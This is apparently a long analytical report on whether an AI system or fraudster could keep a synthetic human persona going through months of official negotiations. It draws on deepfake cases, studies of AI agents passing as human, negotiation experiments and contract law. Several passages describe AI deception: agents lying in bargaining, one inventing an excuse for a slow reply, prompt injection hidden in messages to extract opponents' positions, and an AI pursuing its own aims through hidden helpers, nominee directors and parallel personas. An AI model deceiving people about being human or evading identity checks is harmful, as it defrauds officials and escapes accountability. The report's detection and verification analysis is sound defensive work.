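The other side will expect the representative to remember what was said. In the fourth month, an official may ask why the proposed rent differs from the figure a colleague heard in the first. Software can easily store and search every word, since 20 one-hour meetings at 150 words a minute come to about 180,000 words. It is harder to notice, before giving an answer, that it conflicts with something said to someone else months earlier.

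The representative also has to know about ports and make concessions that fit the fund's supposed interests. A real fund concedes minor points and holds firm on important ones, so officials gradually learn its priorities. A representative who accepts every demand looks like someone who doesn't intend to pay.

A large fund that only ever sends one person seems odd, so the persona probably needs colleagues. Each would need a face, a voice and a consistent memory of what the others have said, because the ministry's lawyers and engineers compare notes between meetings.

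Officials can also check the fund itself by looking it up in a company register, asking who owns it and talking to its previous partners. Eventually they will ask for a financial commitment, such as a deposit or a bank guarantee, and a convincing video can't substitute for one. If the fund provides it, that will make the persona more credible than any improvement in the video would.

### Copying a real person or inventing one

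Impersonating a real executive becomes riskier the longer it goes on, because the targets have more chances to contact the real person or notice what they are doing elsewhere. The executive may give a speech at the same time as one of the impersonator's meetings, change jobs, or run into one of the deceived officials at a conference. Each new person who meets the impersonator might also contact the real executive.

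This seems to have happened at Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, in 2022. Its chief communications officer, Hillmann, wrote in *Scammers Created an AI Hologram of Me to Scam Unsuspecting Projects* that he had received several messages in a month from teams behind cryptocurrency projects, thanking him for meeting them to discuss listing their tokens on Binance. He had met none of them and had no role in listings. He concluded that hackers had made a deepfake of him from his television appearances.

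There is little evidence for the deepfake. Euronews (2022) presented it as Hillmann's claim, and Gizmodo noted that he had shared one screenshot of LinkedIn messages. His post doesn't mention any losses, how often each team met the deepfake, or whether a person or software supplied its words. A person almost certainly supplied them in 2022, if the calls were live at all.

Hillmann discovered the impersonation when teams who apparently suspected nothing thanked him. Better deepfake software would not have prevented him from finding out this way.

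An invented persona avoids the risk that someone will contact the real person being impersonated, but it lacks a verifiable history. Its operator can create a website and a professional profile in an afternoon, but not a former colleague who remembers working with the representative or a ten-year-old entry in a company register. Buying an old company would help with the register entry, but its previous owners and directors are real people whom officials can call.

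A third option is to use the identity of a real but obscure person. The records are then genuine, and officials are unlikely to meet the real person by chance. North Korean workers have done this on a large scale.

### Workers with borrowed names

According to the Justice Department, North Korea has sent thousands of skilled IT workers around the world to earn money despite sanctions by getting remote jobs under false or stolen American identities. People carried out these deceptions, though software may have helped them.

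The remote IT worker schemes lasted for years. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, placed workers at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* reports that a court sentenced Oleksandr Didenko to 60 months in prison for selling stolen identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 American companies.

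At a "laptop farm", a helper in the United States keeps the computers that employers send to remote workers. The worker connects from abroad, but the employer sees a computer in the United States. CyberScoop reports that companies paid more than $250,000 to workers linked to one such farm between July 2022 and August 2023.

It is less clear how long any one false identity lasted. CyberScoop describes a separate group that obtained jobs at 64 companies and earned nearly $950,000. That is about $15,000 per company, or roughly two months' pay for a developer on $90,000 a year. The scheme with 100 companies averaged about $50,000 per company, or six to seven months' pay at the same salary. Earnings per company varied widely, and some jobs may have been part-time, but the averages suggest that many identities lasted for months and few for years.

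Some workers had willing helpers as well as stolen names. The Justice Department says three defendants in one set of cases admitted letting workers apply for jobs in their names. The applications got through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The defendants presumably took the drug tests themselves, since a deepfake can't replace someone in person.

This is the best evidence that a false identity can survive months of regular contact with an organisation, but an employer is easier to satisfy than a ministry. A remote programmer may deal mostly with one team, and the employer judges the work by the code. The workers also did real work, so their employers had reason to keep them and little reason to investigate. The port persona could earn trust this way only by paying for something.

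### A week of messages with an AI

The longest experiment on an AI posing as a human lasted seven days. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) used it to study romance-baiting, in which scammers build a close relationship by text before steering the victim into a fake investment. The researchers told 22 participants they would chat with two people on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent with no human operator.

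The agent used two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that made it behave more like a person. The software delayed replies, split long messages, added typos and started conversations after a silence. Each morning it gave the model a backstory, the day's aims, a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages.

At the end of the week, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% complied, compared with 18% for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007), and several described it as a good listener.

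The comparison somewhat favors the AI because the human partners were university staff with far less practice than real scammers. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may simply have found one app more useful. Among the 22 participants, the gap in compliance amounts to about six people.

The agent's mistakes are at least as relevant to a long negotiation. It forgot one participant's name and introduced itself again to someone it already knew. Participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. People can excuse such lapses in a friend, but a fund's representative who forgot last month's rent proposal would have to explain the lapse to people who had minutes of the meeting.

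Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a week is too short to tell whether the agent could keep a persona consistent for longer. Participants also had no voice or video contact with their partners. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The clues were apparently there during the week, but participants hadn't been looking for them.

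Scammers do not yet trust AI with the whole job. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, and all 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI daily to translate, polish and draft messages. The compounds still gave the final stage, in which the victim pays, to senior people because it called for improvisation and a mistake could waste weeks of preparation. Full automation would also have cost more than forced labour. Both reasons may weaken as models improve, but officials making a final decision about a lease would be at least as demanding as a victim about to invest.

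### Live speech and video

Automated fakes have done much worse when people could see and hear them. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with AI-driven avatars without telling them beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. Software chose every word, and the avatars had instructions to present themselves as human.

Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within 10 seconds, and only 1% said they never had. The clues they mentioned most were unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expression. The avatars took 3.79 seconds on average to reply. They also drifted into long goodbyes instead of ending the call, and two suddenly switched to another language.

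The 10-second figure is probably too low. The researchers asked participants how long it had taken them to realise that they were talking to an AI, so anyone who hadn't realised learned it from the question. In the WhatsApp study, participants who had trusted the agent for a week also said it was obviously an AI once they knew. But the effect of hindsight would have to be very large for these avatars to be convincing negotiators.

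Participants rated the conversation as more realistic than the picture. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with speech alone. They recorded people talking to nine AI voice systems for 20 to 60 seconds, then asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the AI systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real English speakers. The researchers had evened out the pauses, so slow replies did not cause the gap. The systems came close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what was said, but listeners could recognize them by their rhythm and emotional expression.

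Some of those faults may be easy to fix. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, listeners often mistook AI clips with hesitations or breathing for human speech, and monotonous human recordings for AI. Li and colleagues had collected these judgements by September 2025, and newer voice systems probably do better.

Larger meetings may be harder for an AI than one-to-one calls, because an official can watch how a persona responds to others. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes short group chats that mixed people with AI agents. People identified the AIs fairly accurately, although some AIs passed as human.

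An automated voice can do useful work over many calls when it doesn't have to conceal that it is automated. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 70,000 job candidates to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports that candidates interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. The AI's interviews were also more consistent than those of human recruiters.

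eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* notes that the AI identified itself at the start of each call and that people made the hiring decisions. The trial therefore shows that software can conduct a purposeful conversation thousands of times over, but not that it can deceive anyone.

For now, a persona that has to appear on video would do better with a human operator using a face swap, perhaps with an AI suggesting answers on a second screen. If the operator changed between meetings, officials would notice the difference in manner.

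### Can an AI bargain well enough?

AI agents already bargain in text about as well as capable people. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business school students who had taken a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5, knowing it was an AI. The researchers measured how the two sides divided the "pie", the total gain from a deal compared with each side's best alternative.

When only the price of a property was at stake, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains available from a deal in a balanced set of 68 sessions. In 40 sessions about a job offer with several terms, it took 46.2%, and the difference from an even split could be due to chance. Each negotiation had two parties and at most six rounds of messages, so the sessions did not test how GPT-5 would respond if a student returned a month later with a new minister and a different budget.

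When AI models negotiated with each other in the same study, the researchers used software that estimated the rate of lying at 11.3% for Grok 4 and 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the value, but this was in a single encounter of six rounds. Over months of meetings, officials can check claims about rival offers or costs, so frequent lying could expose the persona.

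A much larger contest tested which bargaining styles work. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues asked people to write instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other over a chair, a rental contract and a job. The early version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

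In the negotiations Vaccaro and colleagues studied, warm agents reached agreement more often. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but created less total value for the two sides. The overall winner planned carefully before it made offers. These results are encouraging for someone running a persona that must keep officials negotiating, but every negotiation was a single encounter, and the study leaves repeated ones to future research.

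The contest also showed that AI negotiators have a weakness humans don't. The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made its AI opponents reveal their bargaining positions, a technique called prompt injection. An official who suspects a persona is automated could try the same thing. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites research showing that AI negotiators tend to concede where a person would hold out, and that people can exploit them by persisting, which officials would have plenty of time to do over months of talks.

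Stronger models should have less of this problem. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied bargaining over supply contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the available value and were better at avoiding deals that were worse than no deal.

AI agents have also traded in a real market for a week without human intervention. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents based on the company's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, the stronger of two models got better prices, but the people represented by the weaker one didn't notice.

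These agents didn't need to pass as human, but one still made up an excuse for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. This is harmless in a sale of second-hand goods, but a persona that improvises such details in every meeting creates dozens of small facts that it has to remember and that someone may check.

AI agents are quickly getting better at long tasks in other kinds of work. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that public AI models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

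METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, in which an agent can run a program to see whether it works and try again if it fails. In a negotiation, a persona gets no such signal from an official who has become suspicious and says nothing, and it can't withdraw a remark that the other side has written down. The 27 hours also measure how much work a task contains, not how long an agent can pursue one aim while people change their minds and weeks pass between meetings.

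### How many meetings would a fake survive?

Suppose each meeting independently has the same probability *p* of exposing the fake. The chance that the fake goes undetected through *n* meetings is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so small risks add up over many meetings.

| Chance of exposure per meeting | Survives 5 | Survives 10 | Survives 20 | Survives 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
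| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

A fake with a 90% chance of getting through each meeting would probably fail by the seventh. To have at least an even chance of lasting through six months of weekly meetings, 26 in all, it needs a chance of failure per meeting, *p*, of no more than about 2.6%. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, *p* can be no more than about 0.4%.

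Nobody has measured *p* for a persona dealing with officials. It was close to 100% for the avatars in the video experiment, based on participants' reports. It could be a few per cent for a skilled human operator with a good face swap, but that is a guess.

The number of people in the room affects *p*. If each of five officials had an independent 2% chance of noticing something wrong, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. In practice officials influence each other, so five are more likely than one to notice, but less than five times as likely. In Berlin, the staff sitting with the mayor also believed the false Klitschko was real.

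The model also keeps *p* constant, when growing trust should reduce it. An official who has had ten ordinary meetings with someone has little reason to study their face in the eleventh. Suppose the risk of detection starts at 10% and falls by a fifth after each meeting. The fake then has a 60% chance of surviving 20 meetings, compared with 12% at a constant 10% risk. Because nearly all the risk comes early, a persona that gets past the first dozen meetings is fairly safe from detection in later meetings.

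A synthetic persona can also be exposed outside the meetings. Suppose there is a 5% chance after each meeting that an enquiry exposes the fake, perhaps a call to one of the fund's supposed former partners. For a persona with a 2% risk of detection during each meeting, the chance of lasting through 20 meetings falls from 67% to 24%. Even a flawless performer would have only a 36% chance, because the risk from enquiries doesn't depend on the performance.

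These enquiries are also likely to come at the worst time for the persona, because officials check more carefully when they are about to sign something or hand over something valuable. If a final check catches 80% of fakes, the persona's chance of surviving, which had risen to 60%, falls back to 12%. A longer negotiation therefore helps a fake deceive the people it meets, but it also gives everyone else more time to ask questions.

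### Many attempts at once

An operator who can tolerate failures doesn't need any one persona to be likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 12% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 92%. North Korea needed thousands of skilled workers to do something similar. An AI system has an advantage here because it can run as many conversations as the operator can pay for and handle the twentieth ministry as carefully as the first.

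The attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because a government that exposes a persona can warn others. If the first attempt has a 12% chance of success and each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a fifth, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 46%, compared with 92% if they were independent. Launching them all at the same time would leave less time for warnings, but 20 governments would then be hearing similar proposals in the same months.

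If all 20 personas run on the same model, they may have the same habits of speech, and the same trick may work on all of them. An official who discovers that trick can pass it on, making every remaining persona vulnerable at once.

The number of potential targets also matters. Fraudsters can approach thousands of companies and ignore the failures, as the group charged in Manhattan allegedly did. But there are only about 200 national governments, and many of them share information. City governments and state-owned companies are far more numerous and less closely connected, so they suit this strategy better.

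### Would an AI need a false human at all?

An AI system pursuing its own aims, or those of an operator who wants to stay hidden, could try to avoid needing a fake face by hiring a law firm or a consultant to negotiate for it, if it had enough money. These people have real records and can attend meetings in person, and they would pass any liveness check because their faces are real. They would also negotiate better than most synthetic personas.

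Hired people don't have to know who they are working for. The Justice Department notes that the North Korean schemes relied on "witting and unwitting third parties". Willing helpers can be cheap. CyberScoop reports that one man who worked with others to place North Korean workers personally made $89,000.

This approach moves the risk elsewhere. Law firms and banks generally have to find out who their clients are, so the AI would still need an identity that satisfies them. A synthetic persona might be useful there, because it would only have to last for a few short calls, not months of talks. Paid helpers can also become suspicious, demand more money or talk to the police. Several of the people who helped the North Korean workers are now in prison or awaiting it, and the authorities got names, addresses and bank records from them.

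An AI could also negotiate openly, and then it couldn't be exposed as a fake. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that Walmart started using an automated system to renegotiate supplier contracts in 2022. In the job interview trial, nearly 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI. But officials would want to know which person or company was responsible for the AI's promises, and whom they could sue if it broke them. A real company could tell them, whether it negotiated through an AI or a person.

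A fake human persona would therefore be most useful to an AI that had little money, no company and nobody willing to help, but such an AI would also find it hardest to pay the deposit.

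## What does a demand to meet in person achieve?

Officials who doubt a negotiator on a video call can ask to meet in person. Neither a face swap nor a voice clone works at a physical meeting, so whoever runs the fake has to attend, send somebody else or find an excuse. Repeated excuses are a warning sign, especially in deals where the other party would normally visit. An investment fund that intends to run a port for decades has good reason to visit it, whereas a supplier of office chairs might never meet its customer.

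Meeting in person is a very good way to expose a deepfake, but a much poorer way to check whom the visitor acts for. Fraudsters exploited that weakness long before deepfakes existed.

### What a physical meeting adds

Meeting in person is riskier for an impostor than calling. An operator can run a face swap from a country that won't extradite them, but a visitor passes through border control, appears on security cameras and may be arrested there. This risk deters fraudsters only if they expect someone to discover the deception before the visitor gets away.

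Staff can also handle the visitor's documents in person, whereas software can alter how a passport looks on a video call. Remote checks can partly address this by using a phone to read the chip in a modern passport and confirm that the issuing state signed its data. Staff must still decide whether the holder matches the photograph, and a face swap can interfere with that on a call but not in person.

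Meeting in person also limits how many negotiations an operator can run at once, because a person can be in only one place at a time. Twenty negotiations of 20 meetings each come to 400 meetings, and software could hold many of them at the same time. If each took a human representative two days, including travel, one person would need 800 working days, or more than three years. Officials who ask for only one in-person meeting per negotiation get far less protection, since 20 such meetings would take 40 days. The operator could send more people, but any of them might make a mistake or talk to the police.

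### Where somebody still has to appear

Fewer official procedures require physical presence than one might expect. Notaries, who confirm the identity of people signing important documents, traditionally needed the signer in the room, but most American states now let them use a recorded video call instead. Since 2022, founders in Germany have been able to set up an ordinary private company by video, using the chip in their identity documents. A German land sale still requires an appearance before a notary, but the buyer may send a representative.

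Banks have also moved away from meeting customers in person. India's central bank has let banks identify new customers by live video since 2020, and British rules don't require a bank to meet a customer at all. Romero-Moreno, in *The enforced technical mandate* (2026), treats remote onboarding as a serious gap and cites a 220% rise in successful infiltrations by North Korean IT workers between 2024 and 2025. An in-person appointment would have stopped some of them, but not those with American helpers willing to attend in their place.

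Registering a company has rarely involved meeting anyone in person. In Britain, a founder can register a company online, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity, which most can do with an app. This check makes it harder to register an invented director, but it does not establish that the verified director runs the company.

Public bodies in the European Union have generally had to accept electronic bids since 2018, so a company can win a routine contract without meeting anyone. The public body normally asks the winner for official certificates before signing. A port lease would involve site visits and long talks, though more because both sides need them than because the law requires them.

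In diplomacy, a new ambassador traditionally hands a letter of credence to the host country's head of state in person. In May 2020, during the pandemic, India's president accepted the credentials of seven ambassadors by video. An impostor would have gained little from this change, because governments agree on each ambassador beforehand through their own channels, and the ambassador's authority comes from that agreement rather than the ceremony.

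### The false officials who met a banker in London

The Banco Noroeste fraud of the 1990s shows how little a meeting can prove. In March 1995 Nelson Sakaguchi, who looked after the Brazilian bank's overseas funds, heard from "Tafida Williams", supposedly a senior official at Nigeria's Ministry of Aviation. *Chief Emmanuel Nwude & 6 Ors*, a case record from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, describes what followed. Williams wrote that $39 million was due to leave Nigeria under a contract for Abuja's international airport, and offered Sakaguchi 40% of it. Sakaguchi agreed to meet the supposed officials in London, where they presented contract documents bearing the Nigerian government's name and logo and purportedly signed by the government.

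Owaahh's *The Three-Year Bank Heist* (2017), a blog article, adds that three men and a woman met Sakaguchi and took him to a hotel by limousine. One man's business card identified him as Paul Ogwuma, the governor of Nigeria's central bank, and Sakaguchi handed over $35,000 in cash. The blog is the only source for the limousine and the card, but better sources support the impersonation. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Advance Fees Fraud (419)* confirms that the fraudsters impersonated its governor and his deputy, and UNODC lists Ogwuma's name among the aliases of the main defendant, Emmanuel Nwude.

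The fraudsters then asked for money to cover Nigerian taxes on the contract. They kept raising the sum that Sakaguchi's side would supposedly receive, and each increase gave them a reason to demand more tax.

Sakaguchi sent $191 million in cash, according to Nigeria's anti-fraud agency, as reported in Peoples Gazette's *I didn’t know how $242m got into my account*. The agency counts the rest of the $242 million cited in most accounts as interest. UNODC similarly gives a figure of over $190 million. The charges cover April 1995 to January 1998, so he sent an average of about $5.8 million a month.

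According to Owaahh, Sakaguchi could move up to $6 million without a colleague's approval and kept each payment below that limit. At that size, he would have needed at least 32 transfers. One charge in UNODC's record lists $6.73 million for a single date in 1996, so he may have split that sum into smaller payments, or the limit may have been less strict than Owaahh believed.

The fraud came to light in 1998, when the Spanish bank Santander was trying to buy Noroeste. A fellow director asked about a large sum, equal to about half of Noroeste's capital, that was apparently held in the Cayman Islands. These accounts contain no sign that Sakaguchi ever contacted the central bank through an address he had found himself. One such enquiry, perhaps through Brazil's embassy, would probably have ended the fraud in 1995. He may have felt that he had already checked, because he had met the "governor"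 in person.

The meeting eventually helped prosecutors because it gave them a witness who had dealt with the defendants. UNODC records that the remaining defendants changed their pleas to guilty while Sakaguchi was testifying in Lagos. But police did not arrest the principal suspects until 2003, eight years after the London meeting, and Owaahh reports that investigators identified Nwude through the records of a frozen bank account in Geneva. The Register's *Nigerian fraud duo jailed for 37 years* (2005) reports terms of 25 years for Nwude and 12 for an accomplice, Nzeribe Okoli. UNODC gives five years for Nwude, and the central bank gives five to six for the defendants generally. The Register probably added up terms that ran at the same time.

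### Whom does the visitor act for?

The men in London used false names, but a stand-in can also attend under her real name. Her passport can prove her identity, but not that the fund she describes sent her.

Some stand-ins know about the deception. The US Department of Justice has charged a group, including two alleged "representatives" who lived in Missouri and Oklahoma, over an international investment fraud allegedly led from Nigeria. When the department announced the charges against the alleged ringleader, one of the two had pleaded guilty and the other was awaiting trial.

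Other stand-ins have been deceived themselves. A lawyer may believe that a client owns a fund and repeat this to a ministry. An honest agent is harder to detect than a liar because they have nothing to hide and will answer questions willingly. Officials who judge the visitor's manner will trust a fraudulent deal because the person presenting it is honest.

A nominee director is formally a company's director but acts on someone else's instructions. Many countries allow this, and owners sometimes use nominees simply for privacy. The nominee will pass any identity check, and the company register will list them as a director, but it may not list the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company.

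Officials can first call the company itself and ask what the representative is authorized to sign. This exposes someone who falsely claims to speak for a real fund. It doesn't help if the company is a front, because the people behind it will vouch for their own agent. In that case, officials have to find out who owns the company and where its money comes from.

Nwude's shareholdings show that an ownership check is valuable but hard to do. He was a director of Union Bank of Nigeria, which believed he held about 4.1 million of its shares, including some through proxies. The central bank's committee found that he had acquired 65.1 million in 1998, nearly 16 times as many, for about 619 million naira. Union Bank didn't know how much of it he owned, even though its directors presumably met him regularly.

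The committee had a regulator's access to bank records, which a ministry negotiating a lease usually lacks. Public access to ownership records varies by country. Britain's public register is supposed to name anyone who controls more than a quarter of a company. The European Union's highest court ended automatic public access to similar registers in 2022, and the United States stopped requiring domestic companies to report their owners in 2025. Registers also depend on what companies declare, so a ministry should ask for evidence of ownership and treat a vague answer as a reason to wait.

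### Could the visitor be a robot?

A physical meeting rules out software fakes only as long as software cannot control a convincing humanoid robot. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026), published in October, considers a robot made to pass for a human, with a generated voice and a moving face. Using it on a video call would be a presentation attack, like the silicone mask used to impersonate Jean-Yves Le Drian, but with no one wearing it. The video would show a real object under real light, so it would have none of the editing traces that deepfake detectors look for. The robot could also, in principle, attend a meeting in person.

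Chen and Xu ran published recordings of an existing face robot, which moves its lips in time with speech, through six deepfake detectors and three liveness models. They set each to flag 5% of the real faces in a standard collection. Three deepfake detectors flagged at least 97% of the robot frames in the main set, and another flagged 47%. The other two flagged fewer than 7%, a lower rate than for real people in video processed the same way.

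Those results were fragile. Compressing the images reduced one detector's detection rate from almost 100% to 33%. The best liveness model flagged every frame of the physical robot, even after compression, but also about 14% of the frames of real people in the comparison video. Another flagged 98% of the frames in the main set of recordings but none in a separate recording of the same robot.

The recordings also included software-generated video of the robot. When Chen and Xu hid everything except the face, three of the six detectors rated this video as less suspicious than film of the physical robot, although a deepfake detector should do the reverse. They conclude that current models catch today's robots because the faces do not look human, and they warn against taking the results as evidence that robots are easy to catch. They expect a realistic robot to pass challenges designed for live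 face swaps, such as moving a hand in front of the face, because this causes no visual glitch on a physical face. Checking for signs of life, such as blood flow under the skin, might work better. Neither kind of check has been tested on a realistic robot, and the main recordings contain only three sentences spoken by one machine.

For now, that robot could not pass for a fund manager at a conference table. A future one would also have to walk in, shake hands and sit a metre away from several people for an hour. Even if it succeeded, it would have limits that software doesn't, since each robot could attend only one meeting at a time and the police could seize it.

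### Does an agreement with an impostor bind anyone?

Under English law, a ministry that has signed a lease with an impostor usually can't hold the real fund to the deal. A company is bound by a deal someone made without its permission only if the company itself made that person appear to have permission, which is known as "apparent authority".

In a 2025 case that illustrates the rule, the Irish company Logix had agreed to buy two aircraft engines from Siam Aero in Thailand for $935,000. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Fraudster lacked apparent authority* describes how a fraudster got between the two companies and persuaded Logix to pay into the wrong account. Siam Aero refused to release the engines, and Logix sued. Hill Dickinson's *Court finds fraudster did not have apparent authority to contract* reports that the court found the claim had no reasonable prospect of success, because Siam Aero had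 said and done nothing to suggest that the fraudster acted for it. The court also noted that giving a fraudster the opportunity to deceive someone is not enough by itself.

By the same reasoning, even a perfect deepfake of a fund's chief executive wouldn't bind the fund, because the fraudster created the resemblance and an agent cannot give itself authority to act for a principal.

A company is in a weaker position when it has dealings with the dishonest person. In *Giwa v JNFX Ltd* (2025), a customer was introduced in 2013 to a man named Mervyn, whom he first met in Nigeria. Mervyn said he worked for JNFX, a British payment firm, and the customer later placed ten currency orders through him. The Court of Appeal held the firm liable for its agent's deceit because he had apparent authority, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Of Appeal Finds PSP Liable For Deceitful Representations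 Made By Agent* (2025). In another case, described in Mondaq's *High Court finds investment bank entitled to success fee under mandate*, a company had to pay an investment bank's fee because a man with no actual authority had apparent authority to sign the contract.

Forgery can follow the same pattern. A deed with a forged signature normally creates no rights. But in discussing a case about a forged signature on a company's loan security, Keltie and Thomson suggest that a company may be bound by a signature that its own agent forged.

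The ministry may also have a contract with the impostor personally, depending on whether the fraud made the contract void, meaning it never existed, or voidable, meaning the deceived party can cancel it on discovering the fraud. The difference matters most when the impostor has already sold what they obtained to an innocent buyer, who can normally keep it if the contract was only voidable and nobody had cancelled it before the sale.

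How the parties communicated can determine whether a contract made with an impostor is void or only voidable. McKendrick's *Contract Law* describes two cases. In *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878), Blenkarn ordered linen by letter and signed so that his name looked like Blenkiron & Co., a respectable firm in the same street. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that there was no contract because the sellers had never intended to deal with Blenkarn. In *Phillips v Brooks* (1919), a man walked into a jeweller's shop, claimed to be Sir George Bullough and left with a £450 ring. The judge held that the jeweller had contracted with the man in front of him, so the contract was only voidable.

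The leading modern case combines the two situations. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hudson v Shogun Finance Ltd* (2001), a fraudster entered a car showroom in Leicester with a real driving licence belonging to a Mr Patel. The dealer faxed the licence and a signed hire-purchase form to a finance company, which approved the deal for a £22,250 car after about five minutes of checks. The fraudster then sold the car for £17,000 to Norman Hudson, who bought it in good faith.

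In *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003), the House of Lords decided by three to two that the finance company had no contract with the fraudster, because the written agreement named Mr Patel, who knew nothing about it. Hudson therefore lost. But the judges agreed that when people deal face to face, there is a very strong presumption that each intends to deal with the person present.

The majority's decision leaves the status of a video call unclear. Chandler and Devenney, in *Mistake as to Identity and the Threads of Objectivity* (2004), note that Lord Millett, who dissented, asked whether a "disembodied voice" on the telephone amounted to physical presence. The majority did not settle the point because they were dealing with a written contract. A case note, *House of Lords, 19 November 2003, Shogun Finance Limited v. Hudson*, reports that the two dissenters saw no reason to distinguish face-to-face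 dealings from those by telephone, fax or video link. Their approach has the advantage of being simple, but the majority did not adopt it.

The gap may matter less for a long negotiation than for a quick sale, because months of talks normally end in a written contract. If that contract names the real person being impersonated, *Shogun* suggests that the contract is void, however many video calls preceded it.

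The legal result is different when a fraudster invents a person instead of impersonating a real one. In *King's Norton* (1897), a fraudster wrote to a metal manufacturer as "Hallam & Co", a firm that did not exist. The court held that the manufacturer had contracted with the fraudster, since there was no other Hallam & Co to deal with. By analogy, whoever operates a synthetic persona could end up with a voidable contract. If an AI system ran the persona with no person or company behind it, there might be no contract at all, because software cannot make a contract under English law.

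| What the impostor does | Likely position in English law |
|---|---|
| Poses as a real person, face to face | Voidable contract with the impostor |
| Poses as a real person in a written contract | Void |
| Uses an invented name in writing | Voidable contract with whoever is behind it |
| Poses as a real person on a video call, with nothing in writing | Unsettled |
| Falsely claims to represent a real company | Company not bound, unless it created the appearance of authority |

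The last row fits most of the frauds and negotiations discussed so far, and meeting in person doesn't change that. The judge in *Phillips* drew on an American case that distinguished a buyer who gives a false name from one who claims to be buying for his brother. The first buyer comes to own the goods he is handed, but the second does not, because the seller meant to deal with the brother. An impostor who visits a ministry posing as a fund's representative would be in the second buyer's position.

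### When the impostor wants a concession

These rules do little to help a company that has sent $10 million to a stranger. The money may be on a cryptocurrency platform within days, and a right to cancel the contract won't bring it back. That right is more useful against an impersonator who wants a port lease, a mining licence or a long supply contract, because these are valuable only while the other side honours them.

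Suppose a synthetic persona wins a 25-year lease on a port, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone discovers the deception. The lease then has only a 28% chance of lasting its full term. The leaseholder also has to pay rent, insure the site, employ people and admit inspectors, and its banks will keep asking who it is. Impersonating a well-known fund would almost certainly fail, because the real fund would soon hear that someone was running a port in its name.

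Someone seeking a lasting concession does much better to conceal their ownership of a real company than to impersonate an executive. The company can sign through a director who has real authority, attends every meeting and shows a valid passport. The ministry then has a contract with the company it intended to deal with. If the company lied about its ownership, the ministry might be able to cancel, but only if it discovers the lie and can prove that the lie helped to persuade it. For a lasting concession, checking who owns the company therefore matters more than any test for deepfaked video.

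Some concessions deliver much of their value early. A partner with access to confidential data can copy it in the first week, and a leaseholder may mortgage the lease to an innocent bank, whose rights could then make cancellation harder. Officials can reduce this risk by granting access in stages and forbidding any transfer or mortgage without consent. The contract can also require the company to disclose its beneficial owners and report any change, and allow the state to terminate if a disclosure proves false. The state would then have to prove only that the disclosure was false, which is easier than proving fraud.
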